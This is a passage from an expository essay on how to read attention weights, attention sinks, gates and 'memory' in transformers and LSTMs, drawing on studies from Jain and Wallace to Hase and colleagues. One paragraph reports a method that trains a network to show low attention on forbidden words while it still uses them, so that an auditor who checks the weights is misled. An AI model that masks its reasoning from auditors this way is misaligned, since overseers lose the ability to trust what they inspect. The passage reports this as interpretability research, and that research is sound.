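The relaxation-labelling argument assumes that tokens with high scores for each other are alike. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because the layer computes queries and keys with different matrices. In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) examined what trained networks do.

Before scaling, the score of token j for token i is xᵢᵀ(W_qᵀW_k)xⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the token vectors and W_q and W_k are the query and key matrices. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix W_qᵀW_k into "modes". Each mode has a direction u for the token that receives information, a direction v for the token that supplies it, and a strength σ. The mode contributes σ(xᵢ·u)(v·xⱼ) to the score.

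The mode gives high scores to pairs of tokens that share a feature if u and v point the same way, and to pairs with two different features if u and v are at right angles. Suppose the first number in a vector stands for "fish" and the second for "water", and a mode has u = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and σ = 3. For a fish token, this mode scores a water token 3 and another fish token 0. A layer with many modes like this would collect information about surroundings rather than group similar things.

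Pan and colleagues ran 16 vision transformers from six families on the same 2,001 photographs and measured where the attention weight went. In most networks, early layers gave most of a token's weight to the same kind of object, and later layers gave more to the background and to other objects. The match between u and v was also close in early layers and then declined, reaching zero in some middle layers of some networks.

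Training affected the pattern. SimMIM, a network trained by filling in hidden parts of pictures, gave more weight to the same objects in its later layers, but this trend disappeared after further training on classification. Several other networks also favoured similar tokens again in their last few layers.

"Grouping" therefore describes the early layers of many image transformers better than the later ones. Replacing "attention" with "grouping" would repeat the original mistake in a milder form, because it would name the formula after only one of its uses. But "attention" doesn't fit Pan and colleagues' results either, since collecting information from the background isn't selection under limited capacity.

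Similar appearance can't explain all the grouping that does occur, either. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) constructed a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. Early layers of the network DINOv2 grouped patches by surface features such as colour. The middle layers increasingly distinguished the individual objects, and later layers increasingly treated all the red cars as the same. Li and colleagues think the network initially uses position to tell similar patches apart. A single constructed picture doesn't show how common this pattern is.

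### Do these networks group objects as people do?

*Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) examines whether image transformers group things as people do. In the study, 72 students looked at photographs with two dots on them and said whether the dots were on the same object. They were right about 90% of the time. They answered faster when both dots were on one object, and fastest when those dots were also close together.

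Adeli and colleagues then trained a small extra network to give the same answers from the vectors that nine image networks produced for the patches under the dots. The best result, 91.9% correct, came from DINOv3, a transformer trained on unlabelled pictures. Transformers of the same basic design trained on labelled pictures scored 70.6% and 72.2%. DINOv3's vectors also best predicted how long people took on each picture, although they left some of the predictable variation unexplained.

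The networks' results are impressive, but they do little to justify the word "attention". The experiment used the patch vectors from the end of each network rather than its attention weights. One of the better performers, at 86.7%, was a convolutional network with no attention layers, which had learned by imitating a DINOv3 transformer. Human-like grouping evidently doesn't require attention layers in the finished network.

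The students also had to keep their eyes on the central dot, and the experimenters ended any trial in which a student's gaze moved more than one degree from it. So the experiment compares the networks with how people attend covertly, without moving their eyes, and not with where people look.

Some researchers think that people group the parts of an object by spreading attention across it, which complicates the contrast between grouping and attention. Lindsay also notes that grouping may require attention when objects are new or complex. *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2023) had already used the data from these students to test the idea that attention spreads across an object. Its program started at the central dot and repeatedly added neighbouring patches whose vectors were similar to those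 already included. The program predicted people's reaction times better with vectors from transformers trained without labels than with vectors from convolutional networks. But the transformer supplied only the similarities, while the gradual spreading, the part that most resembles human attention, happened in the added program.

### Language models that write one token at a time

Mehrani and Tsotsos restricted their claims to image transformers, and the feed-forward argument is weaker for language models. While a language model computes one token, information travels only from earlier layers to later ones. But the model then adds that token to the text and processes it as input for the next one, so what the last layer computed can affect the first layer at the next step. This feedback is limited because a vector of thousands of numbers is reduced to the choice of one token.

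Goals can also influence a transformer's attention, because the instructions are part of the text. Suppose a model receives a paragraph about a car, followed by a question about the car's colour. The queries at the question and at the answer depend on the question, so a question about the car's price could produce quite different weights over the same paragraph. The question works somewhat like a cue in a psychology experiment. Because of the causal mask, though, it can affect the vectors that the model computes for the paragraph only if it comes before the paragraph.

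When a transformer generates text, its attention also shifts over time, somewhat as it did in RNNsearch, because each new token has its own queries and therefore new weights over everything before it. Lindsay mentions eye-tracking research in which people looked back at earlier text to clarify what they were reading, particularly to find what a pronoun referred to. An attention head that gives a high weight to "trophies" when it updates a later "they" could move the same information. But a reader stops reading ahead and looks back because something is unclear, while the language model computes weights over the earlier text for every token in every head, whether or not anything is unclear.

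## Does a high attention weight mean that a token matters?

The attention formula doesn't guarantee that a token with a high weight matters to the output, because a token's contribution also depends on its value vector, as the three-token example showed. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio described the weights as reflecting "importance", and many later researchers coloured the words of a text by weight and offered the picture as an explanation of which words led to a model's output. Even without a guarantee, trained networks might give their highest weights to the words that matter, and in 2019 researchers began to test whether they do.

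### Shuffling and removing

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained networks to classify texts, answer questions about them or judge whether one sentence follows from another. In most of these networks, a recurrent part processed the text in both directions and produced one vector per word, and a single attention layer then took a weighted average of the vectors. One network gave a film review a score of 0.01, meaning clearly negative, and put a lot of weight on "waste" in "what a waste of time". Jain and Wallace reasoned that if this high weight meant that "waste" produced the prediction, other measures of importance should rank the words in a similar order, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

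One of their other measures was the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input. They ranked the words by weight and by gradient, then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.37 for a set of film reviews, which means that weights and gradients agreed on the order of about 68% of word pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. For telling hockey posts from baseball posts, the average was only about 0.1. Deleting each word in turn and measuring the change in output gave similarly low agreement with the weights. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a large number of irrelevant words could add noise and lower these figures. But noise alone wouldn't explain why gradients and deletions generally agreed with each other much better than either did with the weights.

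They then shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times, without changing the rest of the network. In many texts this hardly changed the output, even when one word had originally had a very high weight. In the "waste" review the median change was 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value. For the same review, the search moved the weight from "waste" to "was", and the score stayed at 0.01.

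In one task, the attention weights did matter, as their name suggests. When a network predicted from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed its output considerably. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in such notes are enough to show whether a patient has diabetes.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested networks that sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes. They removed one item by setting its weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to add up to 1, and ran the classification again. Removing the item with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, which gives the name "attention" some support. But in networks whose last attention layer averaged sentences, 84 to 90% of documents kept the same class after either removal, even though these documents often had ten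 sentences or fewer.

Serrano and Smith also removed items one at a time until the predicted class changed, which should take few removals if the items that matter go first. Starting with the highest attention weights often took fewer removals than a random order, but an order based on gradients took fewer still. In every network with a recurrent or convolutional part before the attention layer, the gradient order was the faster of the two in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the weight order.

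Both groups also tested networks without a recurrent part, where each word's vector contains information about that word alone. The attention weights did much better in these networks. Jain and Wallace's τ for film reviews rose to about 0.65, and Serrano and Smith found that ordering words by weight generally worked as well as ordering them by gradient, or better. Much of the trouble therefore seems to arise before the attention layer. After a recurrent network has processed "what a waste of time", the vector at "of" may also contain the information that the review is negative. A high weight identifies a position in the text, but the information at that position may have come from another word.

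### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the low correlations but objected to the replaced weights. A network computes its attention weights using parameters trained jointly with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had imposed new weights on each text separately, so they hadn't shown that any trained network would produce them. An average review in their data has 179 words and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights lead to the same output.

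Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether these networks needed attention by training versions that gave every word the same weight. They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for sorting news articles. If equal weights work this well, shuffling the learned ones can't do much damage, so the task is a poor test of attention. They therefore dropped the two news tasks.

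They then trained a complete second network to imitate the first one's predictions with different weights, by minimising

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

The first term measures how far the predictions of the new network (a) differ from those of the original (b). The second measures how far their attention weights differ, and λ sets how much the training rewards this difference. On all four remaining tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter found a network with clearly different weights that classified about as well as the original. But on most tasks, the weights couldn't differ from the original's as much as Jain and Wallace's did without affecting the predictions.

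Finally, they tested whether the weights would be useful to another network. They trained a simple network that processed each word separately and had to combine the words using weights supplied from outside. Its F1 scores depended strongly on where the weights came from.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Type of anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
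| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights do pick out words that are useful for the task. The imitating network's weights mostly worked poorly in the simple network. This is evidence against the claim that attention weights are arbitrary, but it doesn't establish that the original network relied on the words it weighted highly. The imitating network made the same predictions as the original despite its poor weights, presumably because its recurrent part had moved the information to other positions.

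Alternative weights may also be easier to find for some tasks than for others. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) repeated the imitation method on classification, but the method did not produce different weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Wiegreffe and Pinter thought that part of the disagreement was about the word "explanation". An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what produced the output. Suppose a network classifies a patient as diabetic and gives the word "insulin" a high attention weight. A doctor would find this explanation plausible, but it is faithful only if "insulin" led to the classification. The network might instead have used the name of the clinic.

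If a second set of attention weights gives the same prediction, the first set is no less plausible as an explanation, and only people can judge plausibility. But the second set is a problem for faithfulness, because the prediction evidently doesn't depend on which set the network has. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that their results should make people hesitate to treat the weights as the one faithful explanation of a decision.

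Someone can deliberately train a network to produce a plausible but misleading attention map. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes a method by Pruthi and colleagues that lowers the attention weights on a set of forbidden words while the network demonstrably keeps using them. An auditor who checked only the weights would conclude that the network ignored those words.

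### Measuring importance directly

Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone should use attention weights to find out which input words mattered, when saliency methods exist for this purpose. These methods estimate how much each input word contributed to the output. One method multiplies the gradient for a word by the word's input vector. Suppose a network's output is 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the inputs are x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 4. The gradients are 3 and 0.5, so the output is more sensitive to the first input. But multiplying each gradient by its input shows that the first input contributed 0.3 and the second contributed 2.

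Most saliency methods follow the whole computation from the input words to the output, while attention weights describe one step in the middle, where the vectors may already contain information from other words. Attention weights take less computation to get, but a gradient takes only one extra pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova cite work in which saliency methods matched source words with their translations better than attention did, even though translation is where people first used attention maps.

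The case against attention weights is stronger than the case for any particular replacement, because saliency methods have problems too. Deleting a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change because the text is unusual rather than because the word was important. Some methods give unreliable results, and a single number per word can't show how words jointly affect the output. Jain and Wallace also warned against treating gradients as the ground truth that attention must match.

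### From small classifiers to transformers

Most of the networks in this debate were recurrent classifiers with one attention layer, and Serrano and Smith noted that multi-head attention and self-attention might behave differently. Their percentages therefore may not apply to transformers. But the mixing that seems to have caused the low agreement is much greater in a transformer, because every attention layer mixes the tokens again.

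In "The trophies in the case", an early layer could move the information that "trophies" is plural to the second "the". A later head could then give nearly all its attention weight to that "the" when it updates "case", and the model would still predict "were". Someone who looked only at that head's weights would think that "the" mattered and "trophies" didn't.

Small classifiers may also make attention look less important than it is elsewhere. Bastings and Filippova report that making all the weights equal badly hurts translation, while random weights hardly hurt text classification. In a transformer, information can move between tokens only through attention, so the weights as a whole affect the output, but it is much harder to say what a single high weight contributes.

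In the 2025 and 2026 research on attention weights described below, researchers mostly use attention maps to find something worth investigating, then measure the value vectors or change part of the network to see what happens. Some newer models also have fewer maps. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), only a quarter of the layers in the language model Qwen3.5 use full attention. The others keep a fixed-size summary instead of comparing every query with every key.

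### Most of the weight on the first token

High attention weights in language models do not always mark important words. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that in a typical prompt almost 80% of the attention weight in Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B goes to the first token. This token is usually a marker that the software puts at the start of every text. If every head spread its weight evenly over the 64 tokens that the researchers examined in each text, the first token would get only about 7% on average.

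In Llama 3.1 405B, 78% of the 16,128 attention heads on average put more than 0.8 of their weight on the first token, compared with 73% in the 70B version and 46% in the 8B version.

Researchers call such a token an attention sink, a term introduced by Xiao and colleagues. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises their explanation that when no token matches the query well, the weight must still go to some token, and the first tokens are convenient because every later token can draw on them. Full stops and line breaks can also become sinks, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found weaker sinks that appear in the middle layers of models from 11 families and may disappear in later layers.

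### How a head can do almost nothing

Suppose a head's scaled scores for four tokens are 5, 0, 0 and 0. Softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.98 and each of the others 0.0066. Suppose also that the first token's value vector has length 0.01 and the others have length 1.

| Token | Weight | Length of value | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.980 | 0.01 | 0.0098 |
| Each of the other three | 0.0066 | 1 | 0.0066 |

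The output can't be longer than the sum of these products, 0.0098 + 3 × 0.0066, or about 0.03. If the weights were equal, the output could be as long as 0.75. The block adds the head's output to the token's own vector, so in this example the head barely changes that vector. The first token receives 98% of the weight only because the head has little to add to the vector.

Barbero and colleagues found a real head like this in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B language model. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head gives it a very high weight. Otherwise it gives nearly all its weight to the start marker. Of the value vectors they plotted, the apostrophe's was the longest and the start marker's was the shortest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere. Its attention map shows high weights in both cases, and the difference in effect is visible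 only in the lengths of the value vectors.

Multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector is therefore a better measure of a token's contribution than the weight alone, but it doesn't account for contributions that cancel. Two tokens that contribute (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0) both score 0.5, yet their sum is zero. The output matrix can also change the length of these vectors, so it is better to measure length after that step. Later layers might also make little use of a long vector or depend on a short one, which can't be determined from measurements inside a single head.

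### Sinks as a brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues think sinks are useful because they keep a transformer from mixing its tokens too much. Suppose two tokens hold the numbers 0 and 10, and each layer replaces each number with 70% of itself and 30% of the other. After three layers they hold 4.68 and 5.32 and are hard to tell apart. If each layer mixed in only 1%, they would still hold about 0.3 and 9.7. A real transformer does much more than average its tokens, but it has the same problem in a milder form, and a deep model mixes over many layers. A head that puts its weight on a sink with a short value vector mixes very little.

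They tested this in Gemma 7B by changing "greatest" to "best" in a passage about Shakespeare. With the start marker in place, the change had a limited effect on the vectors of other tokens. Without the marker, the attention weights were spread more evenly and the change affected those vectors much more. This fits the theory, but removing the marker may have disturbed the model in other ways if its training text always included one.

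Their experiments with small models are better controlled. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same amount of text, divided into pieces of different lengths. Models trained on pieces of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, and those trained on longer pieces had many, as the theory predicts. Xiao and colleagues' explanation could also account for this, since a longer text may contain more tokens irrelevant to a given query. The two explanations are compatible, because Xiao and colleagues explain why the weight has to go somewhere, while the theory explains what the model gains by sending it to a token with little to add.

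### How the first token becomes a sink

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) links attention to the first token in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to a learned vector called a bias, rather than to what that token is. Each head adds the same bias to all its queries. The dot product of this bias with a key raises or lowers that key's score by the same amount for every query, so a head can favour one position regardless of which tokens the queries come from.

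GPT-2 also adds a learned position vector to each token. The first feed-forward layer turns the vector for position one into a few very large numbers, and the key matrices turn these into a key that matches the bias. To test this account, Ran-Milo and colleagues changed one part at a time and measured the average attention weight from tokens in the second half of a text to the first token. They used 300 samples of film reviews, mathematics problems and computer code.

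| Change | Average weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the first token's own content but keep its position | 0.561 |
| Give the first token the position vector of the second | 0.017 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Set the three relevant columns of the key matrices to zero | 0.367 |
| Set three random columns to zero | 0.563 |

Removing the token's content had almost no effect on the attention sink, while changing the token's position vector nearly eliminated the sink. We therefore can't infer anything about the word in that position from its high attention weight.

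Other models must form sinks differently, because many of them have no query bias or no learned position vectors. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama 2 7B, the weight on the first token jumps around the second layer, just as that token's vector becomes extremely long. The paper takes the long vector to be the trigger. But *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) describes models in which a change to the value vectors removed the extremely large activations and the sinks remained, so such activations can't be necessary for sinks in every transformer.

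### Giving heads an off switch

If heads use sinks to do nothing, they should stop doing so once they have another way to do nothing. *Gated Attention* tests this by adding a gate after the weighted average. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) writes the operation as

ỹᵢ = σ(xᵢW) ⊙ yᵢ

Here yᵢ is the head's usual output for token i, xᵢ is the vector from which the model computes the gate, and W is a learned matrix. The function σ turns each number in xᵢW into a gate value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors number by number. If all gate values are close to 0, the head adds almost nothing, whatever its attention weights are.

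*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that without gates, 46.7% of the attention weight went to the first token. Separate gates for each head reduced this to 4.8%, but a gate shared by all the heads left it at 30.1%. This is good evidence that sinks largely serve as off switches, and that heads need to switch off separately. The models with gates also did better on texts longer than their training texts, scoring 58.8 instead of 31.7 on a test with 128,000 tokens. The paper cautions that these results come from a model with 15 billion parameters and may not hold for the much longer texts and different designs now in use. *What Broke & Why* reports that the full-attention layers of Qwen3.5 have such gates.

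A sink can also be mathematically equivalent to a gate. Some models add a learned number b to the softmax calculation as if it were the score of an extra token with no value vector. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this has the same effect as multiplying all the ordinary weights by

g = σ(log Σ exp(sₜ) − b)

where the sₜ are the scores of the real tokens. With three scores of 0 and b = 5, g is 0.02. Each token's ordinary weight of one third then becomes 0.0066, exactly as in the example with the sink token. The proportions between the real tokens stay the same, and only the total changes.

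Gates make attention maps look more sensible, since less of the weight goes to a meaningless marker. But they also create a new way to misread the maps. A head could give "trophies" a weight of 0.9 while its gate values are all 0.02, so almost nothing from "trophies" gets through. In a model without gates, a high weight on the first token is at least a hint that the head is inactive, but in a gated model one has to check the gate values to tell.

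### Do sinks carry information after all?

The causal mask prevents a start marker from attending to later tokens, so its vector at each layer is the same whatever text follows and can't contain information about that text. The weight a head gives the marker can still vary with the text.

Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, tried to make better use of this position. In one layer, they lifted the mask for the start marker alone while the model processed the prompt, so that the marker could collect information from the whole prompt. Across four tests with pictures and text, average accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points in four models, compared with asking the same models to reason step by step. The sink also weakened, and more weight went to the words and pictures in the prompt. The gains are small, and Zhu and colleagues mention an earlier method in which lifting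 the mask alone had helped only marginally. Their experiment shows that a sink can carry useful information if someone changes the model, but not that it normally does.

Other sinks have more opportunity to carry information. A full stop in the middle of a text can draw on everything before it. In image transformers, which usually have no causal mask, any token can draw on the whole picture. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes two interpretations of sinks in these networks. Some researchers regard them as by-products of softmax or of extreme values, and others think they collect information about the whole picture and pass it on. The paper argues that sinks that look alike on an attention map may do different things, so the map alone isn't enough to show which interpretation is right.

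Even an uninformative sink can be essential. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model on text that always began with a start marker, then removed the marker when testing it. The sink disappeared and the model's average error (its loss) rose from 2.69 to 7.56, which means that the probability it typically gave to the correct next token fell from about 1 in 15 to about 1 in 1,900. A test that ranked tokens by the damage their removal causes would rank the marker first, although the marker tells the model nothing about the text.

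So the marker matters because the network depends on it, but it doesn't explain why the model produced one word rather than another. Networks also vary in how much they depend on their sinks. *Sink-Aware Pruning* cites research in which masking the main sinks did little harm to diffusion language models, which produce a text by repeatedly filling in and revising it.

### "Null attention", "no-op" and "sink"

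Researchers had noticed this pattern before it was called a sink, and the names for it reflect different assumptions. Barbero and colleagues trace "null attention" to 2019 work by Jesse Vig and Yonatan Belinkov, and report that other researchers described a similar "no-op" that year.

"Null attention" suggests that a head with most of its weight on the first token isn't attending to anything. The term keeps the psychological word and preserves the idea that real attention goes to what matters, by excluding the weights that don't fit. Calling the head a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing, is a claim about its effect, which one can check by measuring its output. The claim is nearly true of the apostrophe head when there is no apostrophe, but it would be false of a sink that passes on information about a picture.

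"Sink" means only that a lot of weight ends up in one place, so using it assumes less. But it suggests that the weight is a surplus to be disposed of. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) mentions a more technical description by Gu and colleagues, "noninformative key biases", which identifies the source of the effect but again assumes that the token carries no information. "No-op" comes closest of all these names to what McDermott wanted, because it describes what the part does clearly enough for someone to show that the description is wrong.

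### What attention maps are still good for

Attention maps can still be useful. Wiegreffe and Pinter's simple network did better with weights from a trained attention layer than with weights it learned itself. Bastings and Filippova advise against using the weights to rank input words, but they still consider the role of attention worth studying and mention studies that identified distinct functions for particular heads. They also cite an experiment in which highlighting based on attention trained for that purpose helped people finish a task faster. Such highlighting can help a reader even if it doesn't faithfully show how the model works.

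If a token's weight in a head is exactly zero, the head takes nothing from that position for that query. A high weight shows where the head could be getting its information, so it is a good place to start looking. Barbero and colleagues understood the apostrophe head by comparing its attention map with the lengths of its value vectors. Ran-Milo and colleagues explained the bright first column in GPT-2's maps by changing the parts that might produce it.

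The same approach would work for a head that gives "trophies" a weight of 0.9 when it updates "case". A researcher would first multiply the weight by the length of the value vector, and by the gate if there is one. They could then replace what the head takes from "trophies" with what it takes from "trophy" in the singular sentence, leaving everything else unchanged. If the model's output shifts from "were" towards "was", the head was passing on the information that "trophies" is plural. If nothing changes, the high weight was a poor guide to what mattered, and the information may have come by another route.

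## What do "memory" and "forgetting" refer to in a neural network?

People use "memory" for several different things in neural networks, so "the model forgot" can mean several unrelated things. One use refers to information stored in the model's parameters. If a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", a word that appears nowhere in the text, the answer must have come from the parameters, because an attention layer can only move information that is already at some token. "Memory" can also refer to the text the model is currently processing, a list of numbers that older networks carry from one word to the next, or extra modules that designers attach to a network.

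### A gate that forgets least when it is fully open

Long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent design from 1997, carries a list of numbers, the cell state, from each token to the next. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) gives the update in nearly this notation:

c_t = f_t * c_(t−1) + i_t * g_t

Here c_(t−1) is the old cell state and g_t holds candidate new values. The forget gate f_t and the input gate i_t are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current token and its own previous output. The asterisk multiplies two lists number by number. If a stored value is 5, its forget gate is 0.9, its input gate is 0.5 and the candidate is 0.4, then the new value is 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 4.7.

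A forget gate keeps everything when its value is 1 and erases everything when its value is 0, so "keep gate" would be a more accurate name. Someone who sees a chart of high forget-gate values could easily conclude that the network is discarding a lot when it is discarding almost nothing.

Small differences in the forget gate's value compound quickly. If the gate stays at 0.9, only 12% of a stored value is left after 20 steps, because 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12. At 0.99, 82% is left. To keep the information that "trophies" is plural through a long sentence, the gate has to stay very close to 1. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that if the forget gate is always exactly 1 and the input gate is always 0, the stored value never changes.

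The name "forget gate" makes more sense historically. According to *Understanding LSTM* (2019), the standard LSTM had a fixed weight of 1 where the forget gate is now, so it couldn't discard anything. The cell state could keep growing on a continuous stream of input unless someone reset it by hand. *Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023) credits Gers and colleagues with adding the forget gate in 2000. They named it after the ability it added. Training usually starts with the gate near 1 so the cell doesn't lose information before the network has learned what to keep.

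People often forget things that are still stored in their memory. Someone who can't think of a name at dinner may remember it on the way home, whereas a number that the LSTM's forget gate has multiplied by zero is gone. The output gate is a closer match for this kind of forgetting, because it determines how much of the cell state affects the current output. When the output gate is 0, the stored value has no effect at that step but remains available for later ones.

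### The text in front of the model

A transformer has no cell state. While it generates text, the software usually stores the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them. The context window is the amount of text the model can draw on in this way. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) interprets the stored keys and values as short-term memory.

"Short-term" is accurate because the vectors last only as long as the software keeps them, and the parameters don't change. If you tell a chatbot your sister's name and then start a new conversation, the model has no trace of the name unless the software puts it back into the text. Many product features called "memory" do roughly this.

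But the term also wrongly suggests that the contents are few and fade with time. People can hold only a handful of unrelated items in short-term memory, whereas a context window can hold many thousands of tokens. The stored vectors, even those for the first token, stay exactly as the model computed them until the software drops them. If a model contradicts something you wrote earlier, the sentence may still be in its context, but every attention head that could have used it may have given its weight to other tokens.

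Some designs save space by compressing the keys and values into one table of fixed size. Behrouz and colleagues describe a simple version, which multiplies each key by its value and adds the result to the table. Multiplying the table by a query then retrieves a value. Suppose the key (1, 0) has the value 5 and the key (0.6, 0.8) has the value 10. The table holds (5, 0) + (6, 8) = (11, 8). A query of (1, 0) should retrieve 5, but it retrieves 11, because the two keys overlap and the result includes part of the other value. The network can no longer retrieve the 5 correctly, even though nothing has erased it. Psychologists also attribute some human forgetting to interference between similar memories, so the word "forgetting" suggests a useful comparison here.

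### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Neither the cell state nor the context explains where "Paris" comes from. The usual answer is the feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, base their claim on a similarity between two formulas. Leaving out some constants, a feed-forward layer computes

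FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is one token's vector, K and V are matrices of learned parameters and f is a simple function that usually replaces negative numbers with zero. A memory network of the kind that Sukhbaatar and colleagues built in 2015 computes softmax(x · Kᵀ) · V. Each row of K can therefore count as a key and the matching row of V as its value. The layer compares x with every key, which gives one coefficient per key, then multiplies each value by its coefficient and adds up the results. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the transformer's designers had already pointed out this reading in 2017.

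The formula also resembles attention, except that its keys and values are parameters that stay the same for every text. Without a softmax, the coefficients can all be zero, in which case the layer retrieves nothing. An attention head needs a sink or a gate to come close to that.

This similarity shows only that the layer has the form of a memory. To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles. The model has 4,096 keys per layer, or 65,536 in all, and they sampled ten from each layer. For each of these 160 keys, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings from the training text that produced the highest coefficients. Graduate students in natural language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

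They found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average, and these patterns covered 65 to 80% of the sentence beginnings. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a text ending in "substitutes". Keys in the upper layers more often responded to topics, such as television shows. One key in the fifth layer responded mainly to texts ending in "press", including "It requires players to press" and "At the post-match press". It would be odd to call this pattern in wording a memory of anything in particular.

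The study shows that keys respond to recognisable patterns, but only one person annotated each key, and people are good at finding three similar items among 25. The study also did not compare the keys with arbitrary directions in the same layers, which would have shown how many patterns people find by chance.

The results for the values are more mixed. Geva and colleagues converted each value vector into a prediction of the next token and compared it with the token that followed the text that most strongly activated the matching key. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never agreed. In the upper layers agreement rose to only 3.5%, though this is far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing. Some values did much better. One predicted "each", which was the correct next word in 68% of the 50 texts that most strongly activated its key, such as "But when bees and wasps resemble each".

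A layer usually combines many memories rather than retrieving one at a time. A typical input activated between 10 and 50% of the 4,096 keys in a layer. In at least 68% of examples, the layer's combined prediction differed from the prediction of every value in it. When a value's prediction did match the layer's, the predicted word was often a very common one, such as "the" or "of". Geva and colleagues accurately describe the output as a composition of memories, but a reader who pictures a fact stored in a slot and retrieved by the right key will expect a simpler process than these results show.

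Researchers disagree on what counts as one key. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) explains that some treat each neuron's parameters as a key, as Geva and colleagues did, so a layer has a fixed number of memories. Others treat the whole pattern of coefficients as the key, so a single layer has infinitely many memories.

### Does a fact have an address?

If a layer stores a fact, researchers should be able to find that layer and change the fact there. Kevin Meng and colleagues developed methods for both steps in 2022. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates their search method, causal tracing, with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.001. They then repeat the noisy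 run but paste in the original output of a few neighbouring feed-forward layers at one token. If this raised the probability to 0.46, it would restore about half of what the noise removed, and the researchers would conclude that those layers carry much of the information.

The editing method, ROME, changes one matrix in one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a new answer. For example, it might make the model continue "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Sweden". Meng and colleagues used tracing results averaged over many facts to choose which layer to edit.

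Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact, using 652 facts that the language model GPT-J completed correctly. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved. If facts are stored where tracing locates them, edits should work best in those layers. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between the tracing result and the edit's success was −0.13, so edits tended to work slightly worse for facts that tracing linked more strongly to that layer. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

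Part of the reason is that editing works almost everywhere. Hase and colleagues found an average score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. They therefore also measured whether edits carried over to rephrased prompts and left similar facts alone, and tracing was no more useful for explaining those results. The high scores also count against the idea that a fact is stored in one place, because changing parameters ten layers away shouldn't then replace it so reliably.

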